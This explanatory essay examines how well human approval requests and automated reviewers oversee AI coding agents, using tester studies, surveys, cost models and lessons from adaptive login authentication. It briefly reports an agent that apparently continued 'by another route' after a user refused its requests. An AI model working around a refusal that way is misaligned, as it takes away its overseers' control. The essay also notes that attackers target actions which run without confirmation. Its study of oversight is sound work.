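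That creates a conflict between measuring attention and improving it. The radiologists' planted cases were too rare to change their expectations much. The students saw 50 extra trials alongside 250 ordinary ones, but an agent that faked one request in six would infuriate its users. Planted tests are more dependable for measuring attention than for improving it, and they may be a poor use of effort where other remedies exist. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that they were no better at raising the catch rate than having two people read each image.

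### One dangerous command, 1,053 testers

Anthropic has run the largest test of whether people catch a dangerous command planted in an approval request. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous could run, even if the tester approved the request.

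Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected the command. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' catch rate was about 17 percent early in a session and fell to about 5 percent among people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

Habituation probably explains some of the fall, but the later tests may also have included more people who click quickly. Those people may reach their fiftieth request sooner than people who read, and Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the moment of the test at random. It is more troubling that five out of six testers approved the command even early in the session, before the session itself could have worn them out. They may have brought the habit of clicking through requests with them from other work, not understood the command, or not seen checking commands as part of the job.

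The sample is large enough that chance could shift the overall result by only about two percentage points in either direction. The serious doubts are about what Anthropic measured. It published the study to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default for most individual and team plans, so it had a commercial interest in a low human score. It gives no examples of the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the danger was.

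The testers were also working on other people's projects, so they would lose nothing if a folder were deleted. Like the bank customers in the browser research, they might have taken more care with something of their own at risk. But people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or whether one programmer in seven reads every request and the rest read none. The requests need improving if the first explanation is right, but if it's the second, a company should probably find out who reads the requests and send the difficult cases to them.

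More fundamentally, Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands. Someone who rejects 5 percent of requests at random will catch about 5 percent of the dangerous ones. Users of the real product reject 3 percent of all requests, so the testers who had answered 50 requests may have been doing little better than chance.

Simon Willison (2026), a programmer, discussed the results in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the automated reviewer would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. The tester study needs independent confirmation too. But even if users with real projects and real stakes caught dangerous commands at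 three times the study's rate of 13.6 percent, they would still approve about six in ten.

### Switching the questions off

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had written a standing rule that lets the agent run some commands without approval. Some of these rules allow every command. Others allow anything that runs through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, since a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

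Anthropic gives 5 percent for the first kind and "another 43%" for the second, but does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who have written a rule. The share of all users with an almost unlimited rule is therefore about 48 percent or about 24 percent, respectively. The use of such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. At some point, 62 percent of users had turned approval requests off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

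These numbers are better evidence of a problem than the approval rate, because they show people deliberately avoiding the requests. But those people weren't all necessarily reckless. Someone whose agent works in a sandbox, with a backup of everything it can touch, may be right to let it run without asking. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the sessions without requests took place in a sandbox, which a company would need to know.

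Workarounds also make approval rates hard to compare over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners handle these requests, cites an older approval rate of 93 percent for Claude Code. The rise to 97 percent could mean that users have become less careful, but it could equally mean that the agent now proposes fewer bad commands, or that different people are answering different requests.

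### What practitioners say they check

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about approval requests. Respondents could choose several descriptions of their behavior. 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. Many said they look at only one part of the message, such as the file name (31.8 percent) or the command or title (25.2 percent).

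Most respondents say they adjust their attention to the risk. About 77 percent say they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly a third say they are more careful at work than on personal projects. Another 22.4 percent reject blanket permission and prefer to answer each time.

Familiarity makes people less careful. A third of respondents said this had happened to them over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were so similar that "I stopped caring." Another said that careful review defeated the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something." Deadlines make the problem worse. An interviewee with three hours left to deliver described reading nothing,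 testing the result and shipping it if it worked.

This is a sensible way to ration attention if it works, but a person has to notice that a request is risky before deciding to read it closely. When a deletion request appears in the same box as forty file listings, habituation weakens the quick glance that should prompt careful reading. In Anthropic's test, 86 percent of testers clicked "approve" on commands of the sort that practitioners say they check.

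The two results don't strictly contradict each other. The survey recruited people through professional contacts and online forums, and those who answer questions about permissions may care about them more than most. They were also describing their own projects. But self-reports are unreliable here, because someone who clicks through a dangerous request without reading it can't later recall that it was dangerous. Seventy percent of the respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, and neither they nor the researchers could check whether that was true.

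Salerno and colleagues conclude that products that learn from past decisions shouldn't treat a run of approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may have been tired or in a hurry. For example, an agent that stops asking about deletions because its owner approved the last thirty may be learning from the decisions its owner paid least attention to.

### Why reviewers elsewhere caught more

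People have done much better in two other experiments from 2026. Yan asked participants without a software background to approve or reject each action of a simulated agent, and they stopped 59.6 percent of its overreach. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), volunteers who saw a conventional approval request stopped 45 percent of unsafe actions. Yan's participants still approved 94 percent of the actions that the task required, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 92 percent of the harmless requests, so neither group was simply rejecting everything.

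| | Anthropic | Yan | Hossain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests per person | 1 in a coding session | 7 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 59.6% | 45.0% |
| Harmless requests turned down | not reported | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Main task | coding | reviewing | reviewing |

The overall approval rate was about 73 percent in both of the smaller experiments, far below the 97 percent in Claude Code. Most of that difference comes from the mix of requests. If Yan's participants reviewed requests the same way but only 1 percent of the requests were harmful, their approval rate would be about 94 percent. Judged by that rate alone, they would seem almost as careless as Claude Code's users, even though they would still stop more than half of the overreach.

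Reviewers probably also catch a smaller share of harmful requests when those requests are rare. Harmful requests made up 39 percent of the requests Yan's participants saw and half of those Hossain and colleagues showed theirs, so both groups soon had reason to be suspicious. The radiologists' odds of finding a cancer were about 7 to 1 when cancers were common and a little over 2 to 1 when they were rare, a threefold difference. As a rough estimate, if rarity cut the odds by the same factor in the other two experiments, the catch rate would fall to about 32 percent in Yan's and about 21 percent in Hossain and colleagues'.

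Searching an X-ray is different from reading a sentence, so these numbers are only a guide. They suggest rarity could account for more than half of the gap between either experiment and Anthropic's result. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare, and want future studies to vary how often violations occur.

Session length explains less of the gap, only three or four percentage points. Participants in the smaller experiments answered 12 or 18 requests, so the fairest comparison is with Anthropic's testers early in their sessions, when their catch rate was about 17 percent.

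The content and wording of the request can matter much more. All seven kinds of overreach in Yan's experiment were equally rare and appeared on the same kind of screen, yet 88 percent of participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was traveling. Many people would be glad of such a call, so approving it may have been reasonable even though it counted as a miss. Without the phone call, the catch rate would have been about 68 percent. The other requests described, in plain language, actions that anyone can picture, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. A shell command can be just as harmful but mean nothing to a person who doesn't stop to work it out.

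Reviewing was also the only task in the two smaller experiments. Yan's participants averaged about eight seconds per request, and the typical decision took 16 seconds in the conventional version of the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic's testers, however, had code to finish, and each request interrupted that work. They had something else to keep in mind, like the people who saw a security warning while memorizing a code.

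The 13.6 percent and 60 percent figures may both be accurate, for different situations. People can stop about half of an agent's harmful actions when they sit down to review them, have reason to expect trouble, and see the actions described in plain words. They may stop very few when they are interrupted for the thirtieth time to approve a line of code, and such lines are nearly always fine. Researchers could separate the causes by showing the same harmful actions at different frequencies, in code or in plain words, to people who are either working or only reviewing. Without such a study, we don't know how much a clearer message would help a busy programmer.

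### What to log, and when to stop asking

A company that wants to know whether its requests work needs to record, for each one, the exact text on the screen, the type of action and its estimated risk, the number of earlier requests in the session, how long the user took, whether they opened the details, and what they answered. It should also record what happened next. A user who undoes an approved action within a minute has probably caught a mistake too late, and a broad standing rule written straight after a request indicates what the user thought of it. Rejections need following up too, because one practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests, then watched the agent carry on by another route and couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

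Such a record leaves out harmful actions that people approved without noticing. To find those, the company has to inspect a random sample of approved actions, with the users' permission, and plant test requests. With 100,000 users, one test per user per year gives about 270 results a day. If the catch rate is near Anthropic's 13.6 percent, that is enough to estimate it each day to within about four percentage points. One test a year is also far too rare to change what a user expects to see. The tests should cover every kind of harm that matters and look like real harmful requests. The company should tell users about the tests in advance and reveal each one as soon as the user has answered.

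Someone also has to collect the results. GAO (2016) found that in every year it examined, American airports failed to send their screeners' scores on projected threats to the national database, because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploads. As a result, the government couldn't make full use of years of test results when it planned screeners' training.

Companies should compare how often users reject planted harmful requests with how often they reject harmless requests of the same type. If users reject 6 percent of harmful deletions and 5 percent of harmless ones, the approval request is barely helping them tell the two apart, however often they see it. Whether the company can then remove the approval request depends on how common and how serious the harm is.

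Suppose an agent asks permission before running a project's automated tests, and inspectors find nothing harmful in 3,000 randomly chosen cases. By a standard statistical rule, the company can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 such actions are harmful. If users catch a tenth of the harmful ones, the request stops at most one harmful action in every 10,000 times it appears. When that harm is easy to reverse, the company should drop the request and save users' attention for other things.

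The same catch rate on requests to delete a production database calls for a different response. It means that users aren't protecting the database, but removing the request would leave the danger in place. Before removing it, the company needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on a distracted person, such as a sandbox or a block on the command.

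## When is asking the user worth the interruption?

Suppose users catch one in ten of the harmful actions that an agent asks them about. Whether the agent should keep asking depends on this catch rate d, the chance p that an action is harmful, the loss L if a harmful action goes ahead, and the burden c of each interruption.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the user pays c every time, and a harmful action still goes ahead whenever the user misses it, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking costs less when

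p × d × L > c

The left side is the harm that one request prevents on average.

A 15-second interruption costs $0.25 if the user's time is worth $60 an hour. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and users catch every harmful one, asking is worthwhile when a harmful action would cause a loss of more than $250. That threshold rises to about $1,470 if users catch 17 percent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did early in their sessions, and to $5,000 if they catch 5 percent, as the testers did after 50 or more requests.

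The rule is strict when harm is rare. In his 2009 paper on security advice, Herley did a similar calculation in hours instead of dollars. If an attack hits 1 percent of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, even advice that always prevents it saves time overall only if following it takes each user less than a second a day.

Besides taking up the 15 seconds, an interruption may make a user lose their train of thought or turn down an action they wanted, and the agent may sit idle until they answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that need missing information from one busy person. The model has separate penalties for notifying the person, for taking up their time with an answer and for every period a task stays unfinished. An agent with other work to do can be better off asking early, because the person may answer while it keeps working.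 Which question the person should answer first depends on all the questions waiting, so an agent can't work out the full effect of asking from its own task alone.

### Run it, ask or block it

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) is the model for this kind of calculation. Horvitz worked on LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut read the message on the screen and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

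Horvitz gave each possible outcome a value, then compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking, and creating an appointment at every probability that the user wants one. Asking is less annoying than creating an unwanted appointment, but slightly worse than simply creating a wanted one. This produces two probability thresholds. The program should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

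The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted appointment is more disruptive, so the program should be surer before it acts. LookOut let users set both thresholds. It also waited to offer help until the user had probably finished reading the message, which it estimated from the message's length.

LookOut could rely on its users' answers because people know whether they want a meeting, but an agent's user may approve a harmful action by mistake, which changes both thresholds. Let B be the value to the user of a harmless action. Assuming that users never reject a harmless action, asking is better than blocking outright when (1 − p) × B is greater than c + p × (1 − d) × L.

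Suppose a harmless action is worth $5, a harmful one costs $1,000 and asking costs $0.25. If users catch 60 percent of harmful actions, asking is the best option when the chance of harm is between about 1 in 2,400 and 1 in 85. If they catch 17 percent, the range shrinks to between about 1 in 680 and 1 in 176. If they catch only 5 percent, asking is never the best option, and the product should run the action if the chance of harm is below about 1 in 200 and block it otherwise.

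When users review actions poorly, a company has less reason to ask for their approval, even for riskier actions. Blocking those actions outright would also stop some harmless work, but that loss would be smaller than the harm from the actions users would have wrongly approved.

### The cost to later requests

Each request can also weaken the user's attention to the next one. To include that cost, add a term h:

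p × d × L > c + h

Here h is the drop in the catch rate that this request causes, multiplied by the expected loss from all the actions in the user's later requests.

In Anthropic's tester study, the catch rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 requests. If the requests caused all of that drop and contributed equally, each one lowered the catch rate by roughly 0.24 points. Suppose 50 more requests follow in the session, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $5,000 loss. Their total expected loss is $250, so a 0.24-point lower catch rate adds $0.60 of expected harm, more than twice the cost of the user's time. To be worth making, the first request now has to prevent $0.85 of expected harm instead of $0.25, which raises its break-even loss from $1,470 to $5,000.

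That is the same as the break-even loss for a user who catches 5 percent, because when all the requests are equally risky, dropping the first moves each of the others forward one place, and the session loses only its last and least attentive review. Dropping a request is more valuable when the risks differ, because skipping a trivial one loses almost nothing and leaves the user slightly more alert for a dangerous one later.

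The $0.60 is probably too high, because the requests may not have caused the whole fall. Real work also shows signs of a decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examines human review of AI agents' code, where approvals rose while reviewers wrote 28 percent fewer comments. The paper favors habituation over growing, justified trust as the explanation, since trusting reviewers could have approved more and still inspected the code as closely. But fewer comments don't prove that reviewers missed more bugs, and the paper doesn't rule out that some of the reduced effort was rational.

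If users' attention falls fast enough with repeated requests, asking them more often lets more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. A program scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. In one version, the reviewer made no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then became two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 percent. Sending all 125 actions to the reviewer let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64 percent of the actions gave the best result, letting 42 percent of the dangerous ones through.

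Turan says this follows from the assumed decline and is not a finding about people. In real products, the safest share to review would probably be much smaller than 64 percent, because Turan labeled about two-thirds of the 125 actions dangerous, whereas nearly all of a real agent's actions are harmless.

A product team that considers only its own feature will leave h out of the calculation. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* also identifies this incentive problem. One remedy is a fixed budget of interruptions that features must compete for.

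*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested limits on how many questions agents could ask the user in customer service tasks, using eight language models, including GPT-6-Astra. With a limit of one to three questions per task, the agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the task score they achieved with unlimited questions, and the burden on the user's attention fell by 36 to 73 percent. The measure of burden counts every question and adds a penalty for those that are hard to read or that the agent could have avoided, for instance by looking up the answer.

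Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much the user values their attention, measured as the amount of task score they would give up to save one unit of it. Zhang and colleagues define the break-even value of attention as the value at which two ways of asking are equally good. Anyone who values their attention more than that should prefer the agent that asks less.

The experiment used simulated users, and the agents mostly asked about preferences and details, not danger. Confirmations required by the task's rules didn't count toward the limit. A limit on approval requests would need a similar exemption, or an agent that had used its three questions could delete a database without asking.

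### What a filter changes

A filter that lets safe-looking actions run and flags the others can make the remaining requests more likely to matter. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The table compares two filters, using error rates that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports for its automated reviewer. The loose filter uses the rates for the reviewer's first stage, which has a false-alarm rate of 8.5 percent and a miss rate of 6.6 percent. The strict filter uses the rates for the whole reviewer, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent and a miss rate of 17 percent.

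For the rest of the example, we assume, for illustration, that every flagged action becomes an approval request, although Anthropic's product normally returns a blocked action to the agent. We also assume that users catch 17 percent of the harmful actions they see and that each request takes 15 seconds.

| | Requests | Harmful actions among them | Share harmful | User's time | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
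| No filter | 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 417 hours | $1,470 |
| Loose filter | 8,585 | 93 | 1.1% | 36 hours | $135 |
| Strict filter | 483 | 83 | 17% | 2 hours | $9 |

(The strict filter's miss rate, the share of its requests that are harmful and the users' catch rate are all 17 percent by coincidence.)

With the strict filter, asking is worthwhile for losses above about $9 because the filter removes false alarms, although users are no better at reviewing. Axelsson (1999) calculated that software that detects computer break-ins may need a false-alarm rate as low as about 1 in 100,000 to be useful.

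The loose filter also looks worthwhile, with a break-even loss of $135, but that figure is an average over all its requests. Compared with the strict filter, it sends the user about 8,100 more requests but only about ten more harmful actions, of which the user stops fewer than two. The extra requests take about $2,000 of the user's time, or roughly $1,150 for each additional harm stopped. If they also make the user slightly less attentive, so that the catch rate falls from 17 percent to 15 percent, the user stops no more harm than with the strict filter.

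Even with the strict filter, about 86 of the 100 harmful actions still run, 17 without a request and about 69 with the user's approval. The user stops the other 14 or so. Users might catch more than that in practice, since harmful requests would no longer be rare. But a company that trusts its filter this much should consider blocking the flagged actions outright, which would stop 83 harmful actions and about 400 harmless ones.

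### Where the money model fails

The rule compares asking with not asking, so a company can't use it to decide whether asking is enough. Suppose an action has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 million loss. The expected loss is $100. Asking a user who catches 17 percent of harmful actions costs $0.25 and prevents $17 of that loss. Asking is worthwhile, but $83 of the expected loss remains. For a loss that large, the company needs a stronger safeguard, such as a block or a second person's approval.

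The average loss is also a better guide for some people than for others. A company with a million users can treat a rare $5,000 loss as a predictable expense. A student whose agent deletes the only copy of a thesis can't spread that loss across other users, and no payment would bring the thesis back.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore offers a simpler rule: irreversible actions always warrant approval. This is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to estimate how bad losing a thesis would be. But the book's examples of irreversible actions include sending emails and making purchases. An agent that sends 50 routine emails a day would ask for approval 50 times, and its user would be less attentive when it asked to delete something.

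The decision to ask should also depend on the severity of the possible harm. In *How to Ask For Permission*, Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) proposed that phones should grant a permission automatically if the user can easily undo the result, or if abuse would only be annoying. When they applied their guidelines to 83 smartphone permissions, they found that 55 percent could be granted without asking. Users could grant another 23 percent through something they were already doing, such as picking photos to share. Only 16 percent needed a dialog that interrupted the user, and the other 6 percent needed a warning at installation.

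An undo option can also replace the question. If the software keeps deleted files for 30 days, a mistake that would have lost $5,000 may take only a few minutes to fix, so the agent no longer needs to ask before deleting. This works only if someone notices the deletion in time, and undo doesn't help with an email that the recipient has already read.

When an action could harm other people, the user bears c but someone else bears L. If an agent is about to send a customer list to the wrong company, the customers have more to lose than the employee who clicks "approve." The employer should include the customers' losses in L. It should also expect a lower catch rate, since people seem to take more care when something of their own is at risk. The employee may also have no right to accept the risk on the customers' behalf.

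The hardest number to find is p, partly because people may not agree on which actions count as harmful. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. The model labelled 87 actions safe as the pragmatic reviewer and 45 as the cautious one. The roles were invented, but real colleagues could easily disagree as much about whether an agent may install a software package without asking.

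Attackers make p even harder to estimate. If they learn which actions run without a confirmation request, they will try to use those actions to do damage, so a type of action that was harmless for a year can become dangerous within a day.

A company can sometimes avoid estimating p by calculating how high it would have to be for asking to be worthwhile. For a database worth $50,000 and a catch rate of 17 percent, the threshold is about 1 harmful deletion in 34,000. Few people would bet that their agent is safer than that, so the agent should ask, at least until a better safeguard is in place. The answer may be less obvious when less money is at stake. In the earlier example of automated tests, the 3,000 clean inspections only show that the rate of harmful actions is probably below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, asking would be worthwhile for losses above $1,470, but if the true rate were 1 in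 100,000, the loss would have to exceed $147,000.

### When to check a long task

So far L has been fixed, but in a long task a mistake does more damage as the agent builds more work on it. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied when an agent should stop so the user can check its work. They first watched eight people supervise real agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. Seven of them disliked checking only at the end.

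Most users followed the same cycle, starting by checking whether the current result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error, then corrected the agent, which had to redo that step and everything after it. Frequent checks take more of the user's time, but they leave fewer steps to search and redo after an error.

Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a formula for the expected time. Let i be the last step the user has verified and j the step after which the agent will next stop for a check. T(i, j) is the expected time to finish the task from there, and V(i) is the shortest such time over all possible choices of j. Then

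T(i, j) = confirm(j) + S × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + V(m − 1)]

S is the chance that every step from i+1 to j succeeds. F(m) is the chance that the first error occurs at step m, and the sum Σ runs over every m from i+1 to j. The user always spends time confirming. If every step succeeded, the task continues from step j. If not, the user inspects the steps up to the first error and corrects it, the agent redoes the work from there, and planning resumes from the last good step. The remaining time is zero once the final check succeeds, so a program can start at the end and work backwards to find the best next check from each step.

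The paper gives an example with five steps that have success rates of 70, 70, 90, 85 and 85 percent. Confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. According to Zhou and colleagues, a user who has verified step 1 should next check after step 2, then after step 3, and then not until step 5. Solving the printed equation with these numbers gives a slightly different schedule, in which a user who has verified step 2 should next check after step 5. The published example may therefore depend on a detail that the equation leaves out.

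They then tested the method with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's schedule of checks and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the scheduled checks, 13.54 percent less than the 265 seconds with the single check. Thirty-nine participants (81 percent) preferred the scheduled checks.

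The time saved depended on when the agent went wrong. The extra checks cut the time by about 29 percent for early errors and by only 2 percent for errors in the middle, but added 4.5 percent for late ones. Each confirmation was also 38 percent quicker than a check at the end, because people had fewer steps to consider.

These results are about saving time rather than preventing harm. The user checks steps that the agent has already carried out, and the formula treats every mistake as one the agent can fix by redoing the step. This is reasonable for a wrong item in a shopping cart, but not for a message sent to the wrong person. The agent has to request approval before an action like that, even if the schedule puts the next check three steps later.

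Zhou and colleagues also assume that a check always finds the error. This was more reasonable in their study than it would be in an office, because six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake and finding it was the participant's only job. In real use, a missed error would do extra damage, because the user would treat the steps before the check as correct and later look for the problem in the wrong place.

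More reliable agents need fewer checks in this model. In a simulated image-editing task with 16 steps, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step when 70 percent or fewer of the steps succeeded, but only one check, at the end, when 99 percent did. Even at 99 percent, about one run in seven contains an error. A user who wants to save time can accept that if the agent can redo the failed step. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

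## What does adaptive authentication show about asking only when risk is high?

Developers of AI agents struggle to estimate the chance that an action is harmful, but websites have made a similar estimate at every login for years. A correct password is weak evidence that the account's owner is logging in, because criminals steal passwords in bulk. Requiring a second proof of identity at every login would stop most of them, but few people turn that option on. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) cites adoption rates of 2.5 percent on Twitter and about 4 percent on Facebook in 2021. Some large sites therefore use adaptive authentication, also called risk-based authentication, which demands an extra proof of identity, or step-up check, only when a login looks suspicious.

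### Scoring a login

Along with the password, the site receives signals such as the network address (which gives a rough location), the browser, the type of device and the time of day. Some sites also record behavior, such as typing rhythm. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, published the first open evaluation of a system that turns such signals into a score, using data from LinkedIn. Their formula is

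score = V × Π [R(x) × G(x) / H(x)]

Here x is the value of one signal, such as a particular browser, and Π means the site multiplies the results for all the signals. G(x) is the share of all users' logins that have this value, and H(x) is the share of this user's past logins that have it. R(x) is the value's reputation, an estimate of how likely a login with it is to be an attack. V is the share of all attacks that target this user, divided by the user's share of all genuine logins.

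The ratio G/H compares a feature's share of the site's traffic with its share of the user's own logins. A thief who knows only the password will tend to look more like the site's other users. Suppose Ana makes 80 percent of her logins through a provider that carries 1 percent of the site's traffic, and 90 percent with a browser that accounts for 30 percent of the traffic. Her usual login has ratios of 1/80 and 1/3, which multiply to 1/240. Then someone logs in as Ana through a provider that carries 2 percent of the traffic but an estimated 0.1 percent of her logins, using a browser with 30 percent of the traffic and 5 percent of her logins. These ratios are 20 and 6, which multiply to 120, so the score is 28,800 times as high, even before the site considers reputation.

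If Ana had never used the second provider, H would be zero and the score infinite. Freeman and colleagues avoid this by reserving some probability for values the site hasn't seen yet. They reserve more for a new address at her usual provider than for an address in a new country, so a login from the first looks less suspicious.

The site then applies two thresholds, much as Horvitz's email assistant did. It lets the user in if the risk is below the lower threshold, requires a step-up check if the risk is between the two, and blocks the login if the risk is above the upper one.

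Freeman and colleagues scored the risk of each login using only the network address and the browser, and caught 89 percent of known account takeovers at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. The score caught 95 percent of one automated attack and 77 percent of the other hijacked accounts. A simpler rule, flagging any login from a new country, caught 99 percent of the attack but less than 7 percent of the other accounts. The comparison on those other accounts overstates the score's advantage, because they had already slipped past LinkedIn's existing defenses, which partly relied on the country.

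Reputation data matters most against a careful attacker. In a simulation where the attacker copied the victim's browser and used an IP address in the same country, the system caught 74 percent of attacks with reputation data and 19 percent without it.

If a site wrongly flagged 10 percent of genuine logins and one login in 10,000 were a takeover, it would challenge about 1,100 genuine users for each thief it caught. Approval requests would fail at that rate, because people asked to judge the logins would soon stop looking. But most step-up checks don't ask for a judgment. They require something like a code from the user's phone, and users' habituation doesn't help a thief who doesn't have the phone.

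### How often real users would face a challenge

Wiefling and colleagues replayed a year of logins by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company, to see when a version of this formula would have triggered a challenge. Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono (2021), in *What's in Score for Website Users*, had done the same for 780 users of an e-learning site for medical students. The table shows the median number of logins per challenge for someone with 12 earlier logins. It assumes the attacker knows the victim's password, location, device and browser.

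| Attacks stopped | Telenor customers | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| about 99.9% | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| about 99.5% | 2.4 | 6 |
| 99% | 4 | 12 |
| 98% | 6 | 12 |

Each further gain in security adds more challenges than the last. For Telenor's customers, raising the detection rate from 98 to 99 percent halves the miss rate and adds one challenge per 12 logins, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent adds five per 12 logins.

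With adaptive authentication set to stop 99 percent of targeted attacks, daily users would face a challenge at about every fourth login, but people who logged in weekly or less often would face one almost every time, which is barely different from always asking. Wiefling and colleagues conclude that the system rarely asks for more proof, which is generous because half of Telenor's users logged in no more than twice during the year and so never built up a history of 12 logins.

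Occasional users may not mind one check a month, but they are also more likely to have changed phones or forgotten how the check works. Wiefling and colleagues suggest a lower security target for sites whose users seldom log in, which would give those users fewer checks but less protection. Travelers, people who share computers and people who hide their location for privacy can also face extra checks, because the formula counts unusual logins as evidence of theft. An average challenge rate does not show how much of the burden falls on these groups.

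Most real attacks on Telenor were crude, and 97 percent of those the researchers identified came from outside the victim's country. The company had confirmed only 87 successful takeovers, and these were harder to recognize. Flagging 78 percent of them required challenging users at every sixth login, and flagging 90 percent required challenging users at every login.

### What a challenge stops

The score only determines who is challenged. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues at Google and New York University examined how well the challenges worked. They matched Google's login records with more than 350,000 hijacking attempts, nearly all from 2018, and looked at 1.2 million challenges shown to ordinary users. The last column of the table gives the share of challenges that people passed when they logged in from an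 unfamiliar device and network.

| Challenge | Bots stopped | Phishers stopped | Targeted attackers stopped | Passed by ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "Yes" on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% | 38% |
| Type a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% | 62% |
| Type a code sent to a backup email account | 100% | 92% | too few cases | 5% |
| Recall the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% | 66% |
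| Recall the phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% | 65% |
| Recall the last login location | 100% | 10% | too few cases | 77% |

(Some of the figures for recalled facts rest on small samples. The 79 percent, for example, has a margin of error of 26 points.)

Bots rarely have personal details, so even a weak security question stops most of them. Phishers can ask the victim for the answer on the same fake page that collects the password. A device-based check works better against phishers because they need continuing access to the device, not just a fact that the victim can give away once.

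Asking people when they created their account stopped 91 percent of phishers, largely because the victims couldn't remember the date either. Only 13 percent of ordinary users trying to recover an account passed the same challenge, so a company that measured only the attacks it stopped would have overrated it.

Across Google's whole system, only 47.8 percent of challenged logins succeeded in the same session, while 97.3 percent of users got into their accounts within a week. The remaining 2.7 percent may include thieves and people who didn't try again, so it isn't a lockout rate. Password-only logins had a similar success rate over a week, 95.8 percent, but a much higher one within the session, 89.5 percent. So most of the harm to honest users was delay, which can still be serious for someone who needs an email that afternoon. Google (2019) reported that in one experiment 38 percent of users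 didn't have their phone with them when challenged.

Google's system also doesn't let someone who fails a strong challenge switch to a weaker one. This stops a thief from choosing the easiest challenge, but it also means an honest user without a phone can't sign in until they reach a familiar device or network.

Rare checks give users less practice than constant ones. People who had chosen to use a second proof at login passed the phone-tap check 76 percent of the time, twice the rate of people who met it unexpectedly on a new device. Doerfler and colleagues credit education and practice, though people who choose extra security may already be better prepared. Users of a product that seldom asks may not know what to do when it does.

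### Why a tap became a number

Unlike the other challenges, the tap on "Yes" is an approval request. Tapping it shows that the owner has the phone, but the owner still has to decide whether the login is theirs. In Google's data, phishers got past 1 percent of taps, compared with 4 percent of texted codes. Doerfler and colleagues think it helped that the tap screen showed the device type and location of whoever was logging in.

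Attackers with a stolen password then learned to send approval requests one after another, perhaps in the middle of the night, until the account owner accepts one to make them stop. Uber reported that an attacker got in this way in September 2022, after a contractor had at first rejected the requests. The victim may know that something is wrong and give in anyway, so this isn't quite habituation.

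The attacker may not need to send repeated requests. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If people decide independently, an attacker who has 100 employees' passwords and sends each employee one request has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approval.

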